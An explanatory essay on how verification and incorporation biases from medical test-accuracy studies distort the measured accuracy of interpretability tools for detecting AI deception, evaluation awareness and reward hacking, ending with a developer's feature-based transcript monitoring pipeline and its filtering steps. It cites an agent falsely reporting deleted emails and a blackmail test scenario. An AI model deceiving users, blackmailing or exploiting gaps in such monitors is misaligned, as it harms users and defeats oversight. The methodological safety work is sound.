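# Verification bias and incorporation bias in judging interpretability findings

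## Judging an interpretability tool as a diagnostic test

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model. When a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers have built tools that turn activations into something a person can use. Some of these tools are meant to detect problems, such as deception in a transcript or a hidden objective in a model. They can flag a problem that isn't there or miss one that is.

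Medicine has long had the same problem, because doctors use blood tests and scans to detect conditions they can't see directly. The usual remedy is an accuracy study, in which researchers run the test on many patients, determine separately who has the disease, and compare the results. Two biases can distort this comparison. Partial verification bias arises when a case's chance of being checked depends on the test result and the analysis leaves out the unchecked cases or assumes they don't have the condition. Incorporation bias arises when the procedure for determining who has the condition uses the result of the test being evaluated.

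### The parts of an accuracy study

In *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, a guide for emergency physicians, Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013) describe the standard study as a comparison between an index test, whose accuracy is in question, and a "gold standard" that determines whether the patient has the target condition, which the index test should detect. In one of their examples, the index test is whether a patient can fully straighten the elbow, the target condition is a fracture, and the gold standard is an X-ray. Many writers now say "reference standard" instead, which suits interpretability better because few of its procedures deserve to be called gold standards.

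*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents, has the same parts. It gave agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and put them under various kinds of pressure. The target condition was a report that materially misleads the user. One agent, for example, used up its query quota, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. The reference standard was a separate language model, which compared the agent's claims with the record of its actions and voted three times on each run. The index test was a classifier on activations. The target condition is defined by what the agent reported, not by what it intended, so a researcher who cares about intent would need another reference standard and could not assume that the classifier's accuracy figures still applied.

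### The two-by-two table

Suppose a researcher runs a tool on 2,000 transcripts, 200 of which contain deception. The tool flags 120 of the 200 deceptive transcripts and 180 of the 1,800 honest transcripts.

| | Target condition present | Target condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 (true positives) | 180 (false positives) | 300 |
| Unflagged | 80 (false negatives) | 1,620 (true negatives) | 1,700 |
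| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

The columns give the two measures that describe the tool. Sensitivity, the share of cases with the target condition that the tool flags, is 120/200, or 60%. Specificity, the share of cases without the condition that the tool leaves unflagged, is 1,620/1,800, or 90%. The rows give the two measures that matter to someone interpreting a result. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that have the condition, is 120/300, or 40%. Negative predictive value, the share of unflagged cases that don't have it, is 1,620/1,700, or about 95%.

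Predictive values depend heavily on how common the target condition is. If only 20 of the 2,000 transcripts contained deception, the same tool would flag 12 of them along with 198 honest ones, and its positive predictive value would fall to about 6%. In a benchmark with equal numbers of deceptive and honest transcripts, it would be 86%. Kohn and colleagues describe this problem in a medical study. Its investigators picked two controls for every patient with a spinal abscess, so the positive predictive value of 83% they reported holds only where a third of comparable patients have an abscess.

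The likelihood ratio avoids that problem. It is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 60%/10% = 6, so a flag multiplies the odds of deception by six. The odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9, which is the 40% probability above. Overall accuracy, the share of all cases the tool gets right, is much less useful. The tool scores 87%, but a tool that never flagged anything would score 90%. For this reason, Kohn and colleagues decline to use accuracy.

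All of this assumes that we know the counts in all four cells. The 80 false negatives are the hardest to count, because someone has to examine unflagged transcripts to find the deceptive ones.

### What the tools output, and what counts as a flag

Few interpretability tools return a yes or no, so researchers have to add a rule that turns the output into a flag. The index test is the tool and the rule together.

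A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, using labelled examples of the property they want to detect. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The linear version multiplies each token's activation by a set of learned weights, averages over the tokens, adds a constant and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. The probe flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Averaging can hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt, so some of the designs use the highest token score instead. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that an accurate probe shows only that the property can be decoded from the activations. The model may not use the property, and the probe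 may rely on something that merely correlates with it. The second problem is more serious for a detector, because the correlation may not hold in new data.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Each direction is an SAE feature, and the output for a token is a list of the features active there, with their strengths. Training uses no labels, so the features have to be labeled afterward. In an example from *DECODE* (2026), a feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" stands for mathematics. Dictionaries typically hold between 16,384 and 262,144 features, far too many to inspect by hand, so language models write most of the labels. A flag then means that a feature with a relevant label was active above some level.

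That flag can fail because the label is wrong, but it can also fail when the label is fair. Barez and colleagues describe "feature absorption", in which a feature for words beginning with S stays inactive on "short" because a narrower feature for that word has taken over part of its direction. They also report that often fewer than half of the features reappear when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start. An accuracy figure therefore applies only to the dictionary it was measured on, not to SAEs in general.

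In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model turns an activation into text and a second model turns that text back into an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained such pairs at the AI company Anthropic to make the rebuilt activation match the original. The first model writes a few paragraphs, which include some demonstrably false claims about the text the model being studied was reading.

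The researchers wanted to detect evaluation awareness, a model's representation that it is being tested, whether or not this appears in its output. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, generated an NLA description for each token, and had a language model grade every description. They flagged the whole transcript if at least one description referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. That figure measures how well the grader classifies descriptions, not how accurate the tool is, because a clear description can still be wrong about the model.

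### Models, transcripts and activations

A case can be a model, a transcript or a single activation, and the same tool can seem much better or worse depending on which one a study counts. Zhang and colleagues scored each run of an agent by its highest token score. Their probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that a randomly chosen deceptive run would outscore a randomly chosen honest one about 98% of the time. They counted sensitivity per run but false positives per turn, which is one step of the agent's work. With the threshold set for a 2% false positive rate, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% only 18.9%.

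Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently across turns, a 2% rate per turn would flag about 28% of honest runs at least once. The test set held 37 deceptive runs and 295 others. Reading the 2% as a rate per run would suggest that nearly four in five flagged runs were deceptive, but at 28% only about one in five would be. False alarms within a run probably cluster, so the true figure should lie between these, but the published rates are not enough to calculate it.

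Sampling can also reduce sensitivity. In a test scenario that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model said outright that it suspected a test in more transcripts than their rule flagged. The fifty tokens sampled from several thousand mostly missed the passage where the model said so, and even the descriptions from tokens next to that passage did not indicate suspicion. They call the any-one-of-fifty rule arbitrary and advise using its results only to compare conditions.

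In a safety audit, the case is usually the model, as when auditors check whether a model has a hidden objective. One model is then one case, however many transcripts the auditors read. The same researchers had an AI agent investigate a single model that others had trained to have a hidden objective. Repeating the investigation shows how often the agent succeeds on that model, but estimating what share of such models it would catch requires testing it on many of them.

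### Five ways an accuracy study goes wrong

Kohn and colleagues sort the biases of accuracy studies into five groups and give the usual direction of each.

| Bias | What goes wrong | Sensitivity looks | Specificity looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | The reference standard uses the index test's result | Too high | Too high |
| Partial verification | Flagged cases are likelier to be checked, and only checked cases count | Too high | Too low |
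| Differential verification | Flagged and unflagged cases face different reference standards, which can disagree | Too high or too low | Too high or too low |
| Imperfect reference standard | The standard misclassifies some cases | Too high if its errors coincide with the tool's, too low if they are independent | The same |
| Spectrum (unrepresentative sample) | The cases are easier than those met in practice | Too high | Too high |

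Incorporation bias can occur even when no formal rule counts the tool's result. Kohn and colleagues include failures of blinding, where the person who decides the true status of a case knows what the tool found. In one study, two cardiologists looked at chest X-rays when deciding which patients had heart failure. An enlarged heart on the X-ray was then the best clinical predictor of heart failure, which shows only that the cardiologists gave it a lot of weight. A reviewer who reads the NLA's description before judging a transcript is in the same position.

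Partial verification bias usually arises for legitimate reasons. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies (2025)*, a statistical tutorial, lists cost, ethics and invasive procedures among the reasons doctors do not verify every patient, and they naturally put patients with a positive result first. Differential verification often comes from trying to avoid this bias by checking the remaining patients another way. In the elbow study, all 647 patients who failed the test had X-rays, but only 58 of the 311 who passed did. The investigators followed up the other 253 for later trouble. A small fracture that healed unnoticed would count as a fracture in a patient who had failed the test, but as a healthy elbow in one who had passed and was only followed up. An interpretability team would run the same risk if it investigated flagged transcripts by hand and put the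 rest through a quick automated screen.

People easily confuse an imperfect reference standard with incorporation, since both can inflate agreement. A study of whooping cough shows the difference. Of 212 patients with a bad cough, 27 had the infection. Bacterial culture found 8 of them and a genetic test found 10, so the genetic test's true sensitivity was 37%. Measured against culture, its sensitivity appeared to be 62.5%, because it detected 5 of the 8 patients that culture had found. Neither test used the other's result, but they tended to miss the same people, as a probe and a language-model judge might both miss the subtler lies.

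The sample can distort the results even when the reference standard is perfect. Kramár and colleagues note that requests for help with cyberattacks closely resemble ordinary defensive security work. A probe tested only on attacks and small talk would therefore show a misleadingly high specificity. They also found that probes trained on short prompts do poorly on long ones, and testing only on short prompts would miss this weakness.

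### Selection and misclassification

Lu, Platt and Dendukuri (2025), in *Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, redraw several of these faults as causal diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects. Arrows run from the target condition to the results of both the index test and the reference standard. For partial verification, they add a variable for whether a case undergoes the reference standard, with an arrow to it from the index test. The study then keeps only the cases that underwent the reference standard. This is the counterpart of what epidemiologists call selection bias. Many selection biases involve a collider, a variable with two separate causes that become spuriously linked once a study fixes its value. Lu and colleagues point out that partial verification needs no collider, because whether a case is checked depends on the tool's result,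 which is enough to change the mix of flagged and unflagged cases in the study.

In simulated studies, an index test had a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%. All of the positives, but only 50% to 90% of the negatives, were checked against the reference standard. The estimates of sensitivity and specificity differed from the true values even when the reference standard made no errors.

An error in the reference standard has a different structure. The target condition is a hidden variable and the standard's verdict stands in for it, so every case is present but some are mislabeled. Lu and colleagues treat this as the counterpart of misclassification. They don't draw incorporation bias, but in their notation it would be an arrow from the index test to the reference standard. That makes it a kind of misclassification in which the wrong labels tend to match the tool's findings. The two biases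 therefore need different fixes. Checking more of the unflagged cases helps with selection but does nothing to fix a contaminated standard, because each new case is labeled in the same faulty way.

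## How checking only flagged cases distorts accuracy, and how to correct it

Partial verification changes which cases enter the analysis, so researchers can predict its effect on measured accuracy with simple arithmetic. If they know how reviewers chose the cases to check, they can often correct for that effect.

### The size of the distortion

In the earlier example, 200 of the 2,000 transcripts are deceptive. Suppose reviewers read all 300 transcripts that the tool flagged but only a random tenth of the 1,700 it didn't flag. On average, those 170 transcripts would include 8 of the 80 deceptive ones that the tool missed.

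| | Deceptive | Honest | Unchecked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 180 | 0 | 300 |
| Unflagged | 8 | 162 | 1,530 | 1,700 |

If the researcher drops the unchecked transcripts, sensitivity appears to be 120/128, or 94%, and specificity 162/342, or 47%. The true values are 60% and 90%, so the tool looks much better at catching deceptive transcripts than it is, and much worse at clearing honest ones.

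For the general case, let $v_1$ be the share of flagged cases that reviewers check and $v_0$ the share of unflagged cases they check. Write $Se$ and $Sp$ for the true sensitivity and specificity. A case with the target condition enters the analysis as a true positive with probability $Se \cdot v_1$ and as a false negative with probability $(1-Se) \cdot v_0$. The same reasoning applies to cases without the condition, so

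$$\text{apparent sensitivity} = \frac{Se \cdot v_1}{Se \cdot v_1 + (1-Se) \cdot v_0}$$

$$\text{apparent specificity} = \frac{Sp \cdot v_0}{Sp \cdot v_0 + (1-Sp) \cdot v_1}$$

Selective checking multiplies the odds form of sensitivity, $Se/(1-Se)$, by $v_1/v_0$ and divides the odds form of specificity by the same number. In the example, $v_1/v_0$ is 10, so sensitivity rises from odds of 1.5 (60%) to 15 (94%), and specificity falls from odds of 9 (90%) to 0.9 (47%). Only the ratio matters, so checking half of the flagged cases and a twentieth of the unflagged ones would distort both measures by the same amount.

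These formulas do not depend on how common the condition is. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, works through a medical version with 1,000 patients and a test that is 80% sensitive and 90% specific. With the same checking rates as above, sensitivity appears to be 98% and specificity 47%. The apparent specificity matches the earlier example because the true specificity and the checking rates are the same.

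Predictive values are not distorted, because reviewers picked transcripts at random within each row and each predictive value uses only one row. Among the checked transcripts, 120 of 300 flagged ones are deceptive (40%) and 162 of 170 unflagged ones are honest (95%), the same percentages as in the full table. Someone who wants to know how far to trust a flag can therefore use the checked cases as they are. The likelihood ratio, however, falls from 6 to 1.8 when calculated from the apparent figures. Anyone who applied that number in a setting where deception is rarer would greatly underestimate how strongly a flag indicates deception.

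Some analysts keep the unchecked cases and count them as clean. Sensitivity is still 120/128, or 94%, since the other 72 misses now count as honest transcripts. Specificity becomes 1,692/1,872, or 90%, because 72 mislabeled transcripts make little difference to such a large total. This error is harder to catch, since a specificity of 47% might make a reader suspicious, but a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 90% look like the results of a good tool. The negative predictive value is now wrong too, at 99.5%, and deception seems to occur in 6.4% of transcripts instead of 10%.

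Selective checking also distorts the AUROC calculated from a probe's scores. Alonzo notes that dropping unchecked cases can raise both the true positive rate and the false positive rate at every threshold. The AUROC is then too low, although other checking patterns can make it too high.

Kohn and colleagues give an extreme medical example. A study tested how well pain in the lower right abdomen identifies appendicitis in children. The reference standard was the surgeon's finding of an inflamed appendix, so all 1,366 children in the study had had surgery. The pain was 96% sensitive but only 5% specific, since 95% of the children without appendicitis also had it. Kohn and colleagues say these figures are mostly due to surgeons rarely operating on a child who doesn't have the pain. They describe a milder version from the 1980s, when doctors did not yet scan every stroke patient. A headache often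 prompted the scan that would reveal a bleed, so a study of scanned patients would overestimate the sensitivity of headache as a sign of bleeding and underestimate its specificity.

### When nobody checks an unflagged case

When $v_0$ is zero, the formulas give a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0% for any tool that flags anything, so neither figure measures the tool's accuracy. This happens whenever reviewers read only what a tool flags, as they may when monitoring AI training transcripts. In medicine it can be unavoidable. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) includes the example of a scan for cancer that has spread. Doctors can biopsy a spot that lights up on the scan, but if nothing lights up, they have no site to biopsy.

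In the example, the flagged cases still give the positive predictive value, 40%, and show that at least 120 of the 2,000 transcripts are deceptive. Sensitivity is $120/(120+m)$, where $m$ is the unknown number of misses. Since $m$ could be anything from 0 to 1,700, sensitivity could be anywhere from 7% to 100%. Specificity is at most 1,700/1,880, or 90.4%, and could be far lower. An outside estimate of how common deception is would narrow these ranges a lot, but somebody would have had to check unflagged transcripts, or ones like them, to produce it.

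Reviewers can also compare two tools by running both on the same transcripts and checking everything that either one flags. The ratio of the tools' true positives then equals the ratio of their sensitivities, because the unknown total of deceptive transcripts cancels. A tool that finds 120 deceptive transcripts is twice as sensitive as one that finds 60, but the actual sensitivities remain unknown and could be 60% and 30%, or 10% and 5%.

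### The Begg–Greenes correction

Once reviewers have checked some unflagged cases, a method that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 can estimate what they would have found in the rest. Suppose reviewers find $a$ deceptive and $b$ honest transcripts among the flagged ones they check, and $c$ deceptive and $d$ honest among the unflagged ones. With $N_1$ flagged and $N_0$ unflagged transcripts in all, the corrected sensitivity is

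$$\frac{N_1 \cdot \frac{a}{a+b}}{N_1 \cdot \frac{a}{a+b} + N_0 \cdot \frac{c}{c+d}}$$

Each term scales the rate of deception among the checked transcripts up to the whole row. The 8 misses among the 170 checked unflagged transcripts become 80 among 1,700. The flagged row needs no scaling, so sensitivity is 120/(120 + 80), or 60%. The 162 honest transcripts likewise become 1,620, so specificity is 1,620/(1,620 + 180), or 90%. Both estimates match the true values.

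Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues (2016) describe the same correction another way in *Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies*. Each checked case is weighted by the inverse of its chance of being checked, so every unflagged transcript in the sample counts as ten. This version also works for scores, where the chance of being checked may change gradually along the scale.

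Correction can change accuracy estimates drastically. Alonzo applies the method to a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain. The index test was an ultrasound of the heart under stress, and the reference standard was an X-ray of the coronary arteries. Of the 80 patients with a positive ultrasound, 50 had the X-ray, and 43 of those had coronary disease. Of the 407 patients with a negative ultrasound, only 28 had the X-ray, and 15 of those had the disease. Compared with estimates from the checked patients alone, correction lowers sensitivity from 74% to 24% and raises specificity from 65% to 94%.

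The uncorrected pair of sensitivity and specificity is certainly wrong. Alonzo describes a method that tries every possible way of filling in the missing results and plots the resulting pairs. The uncorrected pair lies outside the plotted region, because any way of filling in the results that gives a sensitivity of 74% also gives a specificity above 91%.

The corrected sensitivity of 24% is much less certain. More than half of the checked patients with a negative ultrasound had coronary disease, and the correction assumes the same rate among the 379 whom nobody checked. It seems more likely that doctors sent patients for checking when something other than the ultrasound worried them. In that case, the unchecked patients were healthier and the true sensitivity was higher. Without any assumption about the unchecked patients, the data are consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from 10% to 83%.

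### When reviewers choose what to check

The Begg–Greenes correction assumes that, among cases with the same test result, reviewers choose which to check without regard to anything connected with the true status. This assumption holds when reviewers pick cases at random, but usually not when they follow a hunch.

Suppose reviewers pick 170 unflagged transcripts that strike them as odd, and 24 of these turn out to be deceptive. Scaling up gives an estimated 240 misses and a sensitivity of 33%, far below the true 60%. If they instead pick short transcripts to save time, and short transcripts rarely contain deception, they might find 2 misses, which scale up to 20 and give a sensitivity of 86%.

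The appendicitis study has this fault as well. When checking depends only on the test result, multiplying the odds of sensitivity by the odds of specificity cancels the factor $v_1/v_0$. In the transcript example, the product is 13.5 both before and after the distortion. For abdominal pain it is about 1.3, barely above the 1 of a worthless sign. So if pain alone had decided which children had surgery, it would be close to useless as a sign of appendicitis. A better explanation is that surgeons operated on children without the pain only when other findings pointed strongly to appendicitis. The Begg–Greenes method could not correct the study even if the number of children who never had surgery were known.

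If researchers know and have recorded what influenced the choice of cases to check, they can group the cases by that factor and apply the correction within each group. Suppose 200 of the 1,700 unflagged transcripts contain an error message, and these 200 include 50 of the 80 misses. Reviewers find them interesting, so they read 100 of them and only 50 of the other 1,500. They would expect to find 25 misses among the transcripts with error messages and 1 among the rest. Pooling the groups scales 26 misses in 150 transcripts up to 295 in 1,700, which gives a sensitivity of 29%. Scaling each group separately gives 50 + 30 = 80 misses, and the sensitivity is 60% again. Alonzo therefore advises investigators to record every factor that may affect the decision to check a case.

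Multiple imputation does this when there are too many factors to divide the cases into separate groups. The researcher fits a model to the checked cases that predicts true status from everything on record. The computer then randomly assigns each unchecked case a status according to its predicted probability, which produces a complete dataset. It repeats this many times, calculates sensitivity and specificity in each dataset, and averages them. The confidence interval includes the variation between datasets, so it reflects some of the uncertainty about the missing results. According to Alonzo, a comparison of the two methods found similar results when the reasons for checking were simple and favored multiple imputation when they were complicated or unknown. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023), a review of methods, adds that multiple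 imputation performs better in small samples and when many cases are unchecked.

The correction still relies on recorded information. If reviewers acted on something nobody wrote down, the researcher can only try different assumptions about how strongly it influenced them. One extension of the Begg–Greenes method does this by varying how many times likelier reviewers were to pick a deceptive transcript than an honest one with the same test result. For the reviewers who found 24 misses in 170 odd-looking transcripts, sensitivity is 33% if they had no such tendency, 58% if they were three times likelier to pick deceptive transcripts, and 69% if they were five times likelier. Nobody knows the right multiple, so sensitivity should be reported as a range.

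*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* shows how much the assumption can matter in real data. Of 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, only 471 went on to have the reference standard, an X-ray of the coronary arteries.

| Analysis | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked patients only | 97.5% | 14.4% | 45.7% |
| Begg–Greenes | 81.9% | 59.2% | 45.7% |
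| Multiple imputation | 80.3% | 58.7% | 45.7% |
| Model in which checking may depend on the disease itself | 71.2% | 64.4% | 65.5% |

All three corrections give figures far from the uncorrected ones, but they give different estimates of the scan's accuracy. The last model also changes the positive predictive value, which is unbiased without correction only when checking depends on the test result alone. De Groot and colleagues point out that the available data cannot be used to test whether recorded information explains who was checked, because the information that would show otherwise is missing.

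### How a few misses decide the answer

Even when the assumption holds, the corrected sensitivity depends on very few cases. In the transcript example, a random sample of 170 contains 8 misses on average. If it contained 4, the corrected sensitivity would be 75%, and if it contained 12, it would be 50%. Close to one sample in five would contain 4 or fewer misses, or 12 or more.

The standard error of the corrected sensitivity shows where the trouble comes from. With $N$ for the total number of cases and the other letters as before, it is

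$$Se(1-Se)\sqrt{\frac{N}{N_0 N_1} + \frac{b}{a(a+b)} + \frac{d}{c(c+d)}}$$

In the example, the three terms under the root are about 0.004, 0.005 and 0.119. The third, which depends on the 8 misses, accounts for 93% of the variance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 77%. Reading more flagged transcripts would barely narrow it, but reading 680 unflagged transcripts instead of 170 would narrow it to between 51% and 69%.

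The problem is familiar from cancer screening. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, imagine a study of 500 patients in which 40 of the 400 with normal scans have a biopsy anyway. If 5 of those 40 have cancer, the corrected sensitivity is 57%. It is 77% if 2 do, 87% if 1 does, and 100% if none do. One patient's biopsy result can change the estimate by ten points or more.

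They then simulated 5,000 people, a tenth of whom had the disease, and a test with a true AUROC of 0.750. About 10% of the people underwent the reference standard, and people with higher test scores were more likely to be selected. The researchers repeated the selection five times on the same 5,000 people and corrected each result, counting people with the disease who scored in the lower half as misses.

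| Run | Checked in the lower half | Misses found | Corrected AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 0.690 |
| 2 | 64 | 4 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 40 | 2 | 0.550 |
| 4 | 61 | 0 | 0.812 |
| 5 | 65 | 3 | 0.790 |

An AUROC of 0.550 is hardly better than chance, while 0.852 is fairly good. The results depend on where on the scale the misses occur as well as how many there are. People in the lowest tenth had a 0.6% chance of being checked, so a single miss there can represent well over a hundred people.

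Over 2,000 repetitions, the average corrected AUROC was 0.758, so the correction had removed nearly all of the bias. But the individual results were too scattered to be of much use, with the middle 95% falling between 0.577 and 0.860. Cronin and Vickers calculate that such a study of 5,000 participants is about as precise as a fully checked study of 100. The 95% confidence intervals were also unreliable, containing the true value only 77% of the time.

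The corrected estimate is more stable when there are more misses. One heart study had 32 misses and reported a corrected sensitivity of 65%. Cronin and Vickers estimate that it would have been 68% with 25 misses and 62% with 40.

### When the sample contains no misses

If reviewers check a sample of unflagged cases and find no misses, the corrected sensitivity is 100%, however small the sample. A study of self-collected swabs for detecting cervical cancer reported 100% sensitivity, but only 122 of its 435 participants had undergone the reference standard. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one miss would have lowered the result to 70%. Resampling the data to get a confidence interval doesn't help, because no resample can contain a miss if the original data has none.

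When no misses turn up in a sample, it is better to ask how common they could still be. If a fraction $p$ of the unflagged cases have the target condition, a random sample of $n$ contains none of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately $3/n$. So a researcher who finds no misses in $n$ cases can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give this rule for samples larger than 30 and recommend it to surgeons who have not yet had a serious complication with a new operation.

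If the 170 transcripts had contained no deception, the rate among unflagged transcripts could still be as high as 3/170, or 1.8%, which would mean 30 misses among 1,700. The tool's sensitivity would then be at least 120/150, or 80%, which is useful but much weaker than 100%.

The same clean sample is much weaker evidence when the target condition is rare. In the version with only 20 deceptive transcripts, the tool flags 12 and misses 8. A random tenth of the 1,790 unflagged transcripts would contain none of those 8 about 43% of the time. The bound is again 30 misses, because it equals 3 divided by the share of unflagged cases sampled. But with only 12 true positives, this shows only that sensitivity is at least 12/42, or 29%.

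The limit $3/n$ applies to the share of unflagged cases that have the condition, which is easy to confuse with the share of cases with the condition that the tool misses. Appelboam, Reuben and colleagues came close to this mistake when planning the study reported in *Elbow extension test to rule out elbow fracture*. They reasoned that if 300 adults could straighten the elbow and none had a fracture, the test's sensitivity would be at least 99%. Strictly, that result would show that at most 1% of such patients have a fracture. The two limits are nearly equal for their adult patients only because the test caught 311 fractures, about as many as there were adults who passed it. When the condition is rare, the two limits differ greatly.

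### Planning a random sample of unflagged cases

The surest way to satisfy the assumption behind the correction is to randomly select which unflagged cases to check. The researcher then knows each case's chance of being checked, because the study plan set it, and doesn't have to guess how reviewers chose cases. Naaktgeboren and colleagues cite a cervical cancer screening study in which only a random subset of the women with no visible abnormality had the more invasive examination.

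Naaktgeboren and colleagues know of no ready-made calculation for the sample size and ask researchers to justify the number they choose. The standard error above can serve as a rough guide if the researcher guesses the tool's sensitivity and how common the condition is. The important quantity is the number of misses the sample is likely to contain. It is therefore risky to decide on the sample after looking at the flagged cases, when the budget may be spent and reviewers already have opinions about where to look.

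Which cases reviewers check can matter more than how many they check. In one of Cronin and Vickers' simulations, 60% of people underwent the reference standard, but almost none of those in the lowest three tenths of the scale did. The middle 95% of corrected AUROCs ranged from 0.552 to 0.819. In another simulation, only 10% underwent it, but the checks were spread fairly evenly, and the range narrowed to 0.677 to 0.820. A researcher with a probe can therefore check more cases near the threshold, where misses are probably more common, but should give cases in every part of the scale a real chance of being checked.

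In a study of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, many cancers may have gone undetected at low PSA levels, where few men had biopsies. The investigators corrected for selective biopsies and reported an AUROC of 0.86 for men under 60. From the published figures, Cronin and Vickers infer that the study had found no cancers below a PSA of 0.9, a group of roughly 2,300 men. Finding one cancer in that group would have cut the AUROC to 0.78. Using a separate trial that took biopsies regardless of PSA, they estimate that the group had well over 100 cancers.

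In medicine, checking a random sample means unpleasant procedures for people who are probably healthy, and Cronin and Vickers leave open whether that is worth it for any given disease. Reading unflagged transcripts harms nobody, but it takes reviewers' time, and a lot of it when the condition is rare. With 8 misses among 1,790 transcripts, even reading all of them would leave a wide interval around the sensitivity, because it would be based on only 20 deceptive transcripts. The researcher would need more deceptive transcripts, since a better correction would not solve this. For rare conditions, *Development of practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low-prevalence situations* collects six study designs that reduce the total sample or the number of cases that need the more burdensome procedure.

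### A cheaper check for the unflagged cases

Giving the unflagged cases a less accurate check replaces partial verification with differential verification. Suppose reviewers investigate the 300 flagged transcripts by hand and put the other 1,700 through an automated screen that detects a quarter of the deceptive ones and never raises a false alarm. The screen finds 20 of the tool's 80 misses, so the tool's sensitivity appears to be 120/140, or 86%, when it is actually 60%. Counting unchecked cases as honest is the limiting case, equivalent to using a screen that never finds anything. If the screen also wrongly labels 5% of the honest transcripts it checks as deceptive, it adds 81 false misses, and the tool's apparent sensitivity falls to 54%. The direction of the bias depends on the errors of the less accurate check, as Stahlmann and colleagues also note.

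In the elbow study, 58 adults passed the test but had an X-ray anyway, which makes it possible to estimate the bias. Adults who passed were supposed to get a telephone call after 7 to 10 days and be recalled if they still had trouble. Most of the 58 had an X-ray only because temporary staff did not know the protocol or misunderstood it. Two of the 58 (3.4%) had a fracture, while 3 fractures were found among the 253 adults who had only the follow-up (1.2%).

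A staff mix-up is close to a random draw, so the 58 probably resemble the rest. On that assumption, Kohn and colleagues estimate that X-rays would have revealed about 6 more fractures among the 253. The estimated number of missed fractures more than doubles, from 5 to 11, which lowers the test's sensitivity in adults from 98.4% to 96.6%.

De Groot and colleagues reanalyzed the study with children included and applied the correction to all 181 patients who had passed the test and had an X-ray at the first visit. The negative predictive value fell below the 97% they regarded as desirable. However, 123 of the 181 were children, and Appelboam and colleagues had let the treating practitioner decide which children to X-ray. Twelve of the 123 had fractures, while follow-up found none in the other children. Practitioners presumably picked the children whose elbows looked worse, so a correction that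 treats the choice as random probably overcorrects. Among the 58 adults who had X-rays, the negative predictive value was 96.6%, also below 97%, but one fewer fracture would have raised it to 98.3%.

The cheaper check may also measure something different from the full one. Appelboam and colleagues regard most of the fractures that the test missed as minor, though two adults needed a change in treatment. If the question is whether a patient needs treatment, the phone call may be the more relevant standard. De Groot and colleagues make the same point about appendicitis, where examining the appendix under a microscope can reveal inflammation that would have cleared up by itself. They advise reporting accuracy separately for each reference standard instead of merging the two. When the test result alone determines which standard a case gets, Naaktgeboren and colleagues recommend reporting predictive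 values, which a reader can interpret one standard at a time. For the transcripts, that would mean reporting the share of flagged ones that proved deceptive on investigation and the share of unflagged ones that passed the screen.

A team that needs the sensitivity itself can still use a quick screen. It can run the screen on all the transcripts, then have reviewers investigate a random sample of the unflagged ones by hand, sampling a larger share of those the screen marked positive. The team then scales up the sample counts separately for each screen result, as it does for the other recorded factors, and uses only the hand investigation as the reference standard.

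## Selective checking in interpretability audits and monitoring

AI developers now use interpretability tools to search far more transcripts than people could read, and reviewers then check the few that a tool flags. This can cause partial verification bias, depending on what the developer concludes from the search.

### How Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a published account of the model's abilities and risks, describes one such search. Anthropic released the model only to selected partners, largely because of its skill at hacking. In this search, the cases are transcripts from post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a model trained on general text into an assistant.

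The researchers used an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They listed concepts in advance, including deception, unsafe behavior, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task properly). To find features for these concepts, they used an automated pipeline to build contrastive pairs, which are matched texts with and without a given concept. They then added features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts from their alignment investigations.

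Anthropic sampled transcripts from time to time and recorded the highest activation of the features on each one. It flagged a transcript if this maximum fell in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set, whose contents it does not describe. A pipeline based on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, then grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters. Several more steps reduced the number that people had to read.

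| Step | Transcripts that drop out |
|---|---|
| Periodic sampling | Those outside the sample |
| 99th-percentile cutoff | Those with weaker activations |
| Removing uninteresting clusters | Those where, for example, the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction |
| Filtering the remaining clusters | Those without notable or concerning behavior |
| Reading by hand | Those outside the most concerning clusters |

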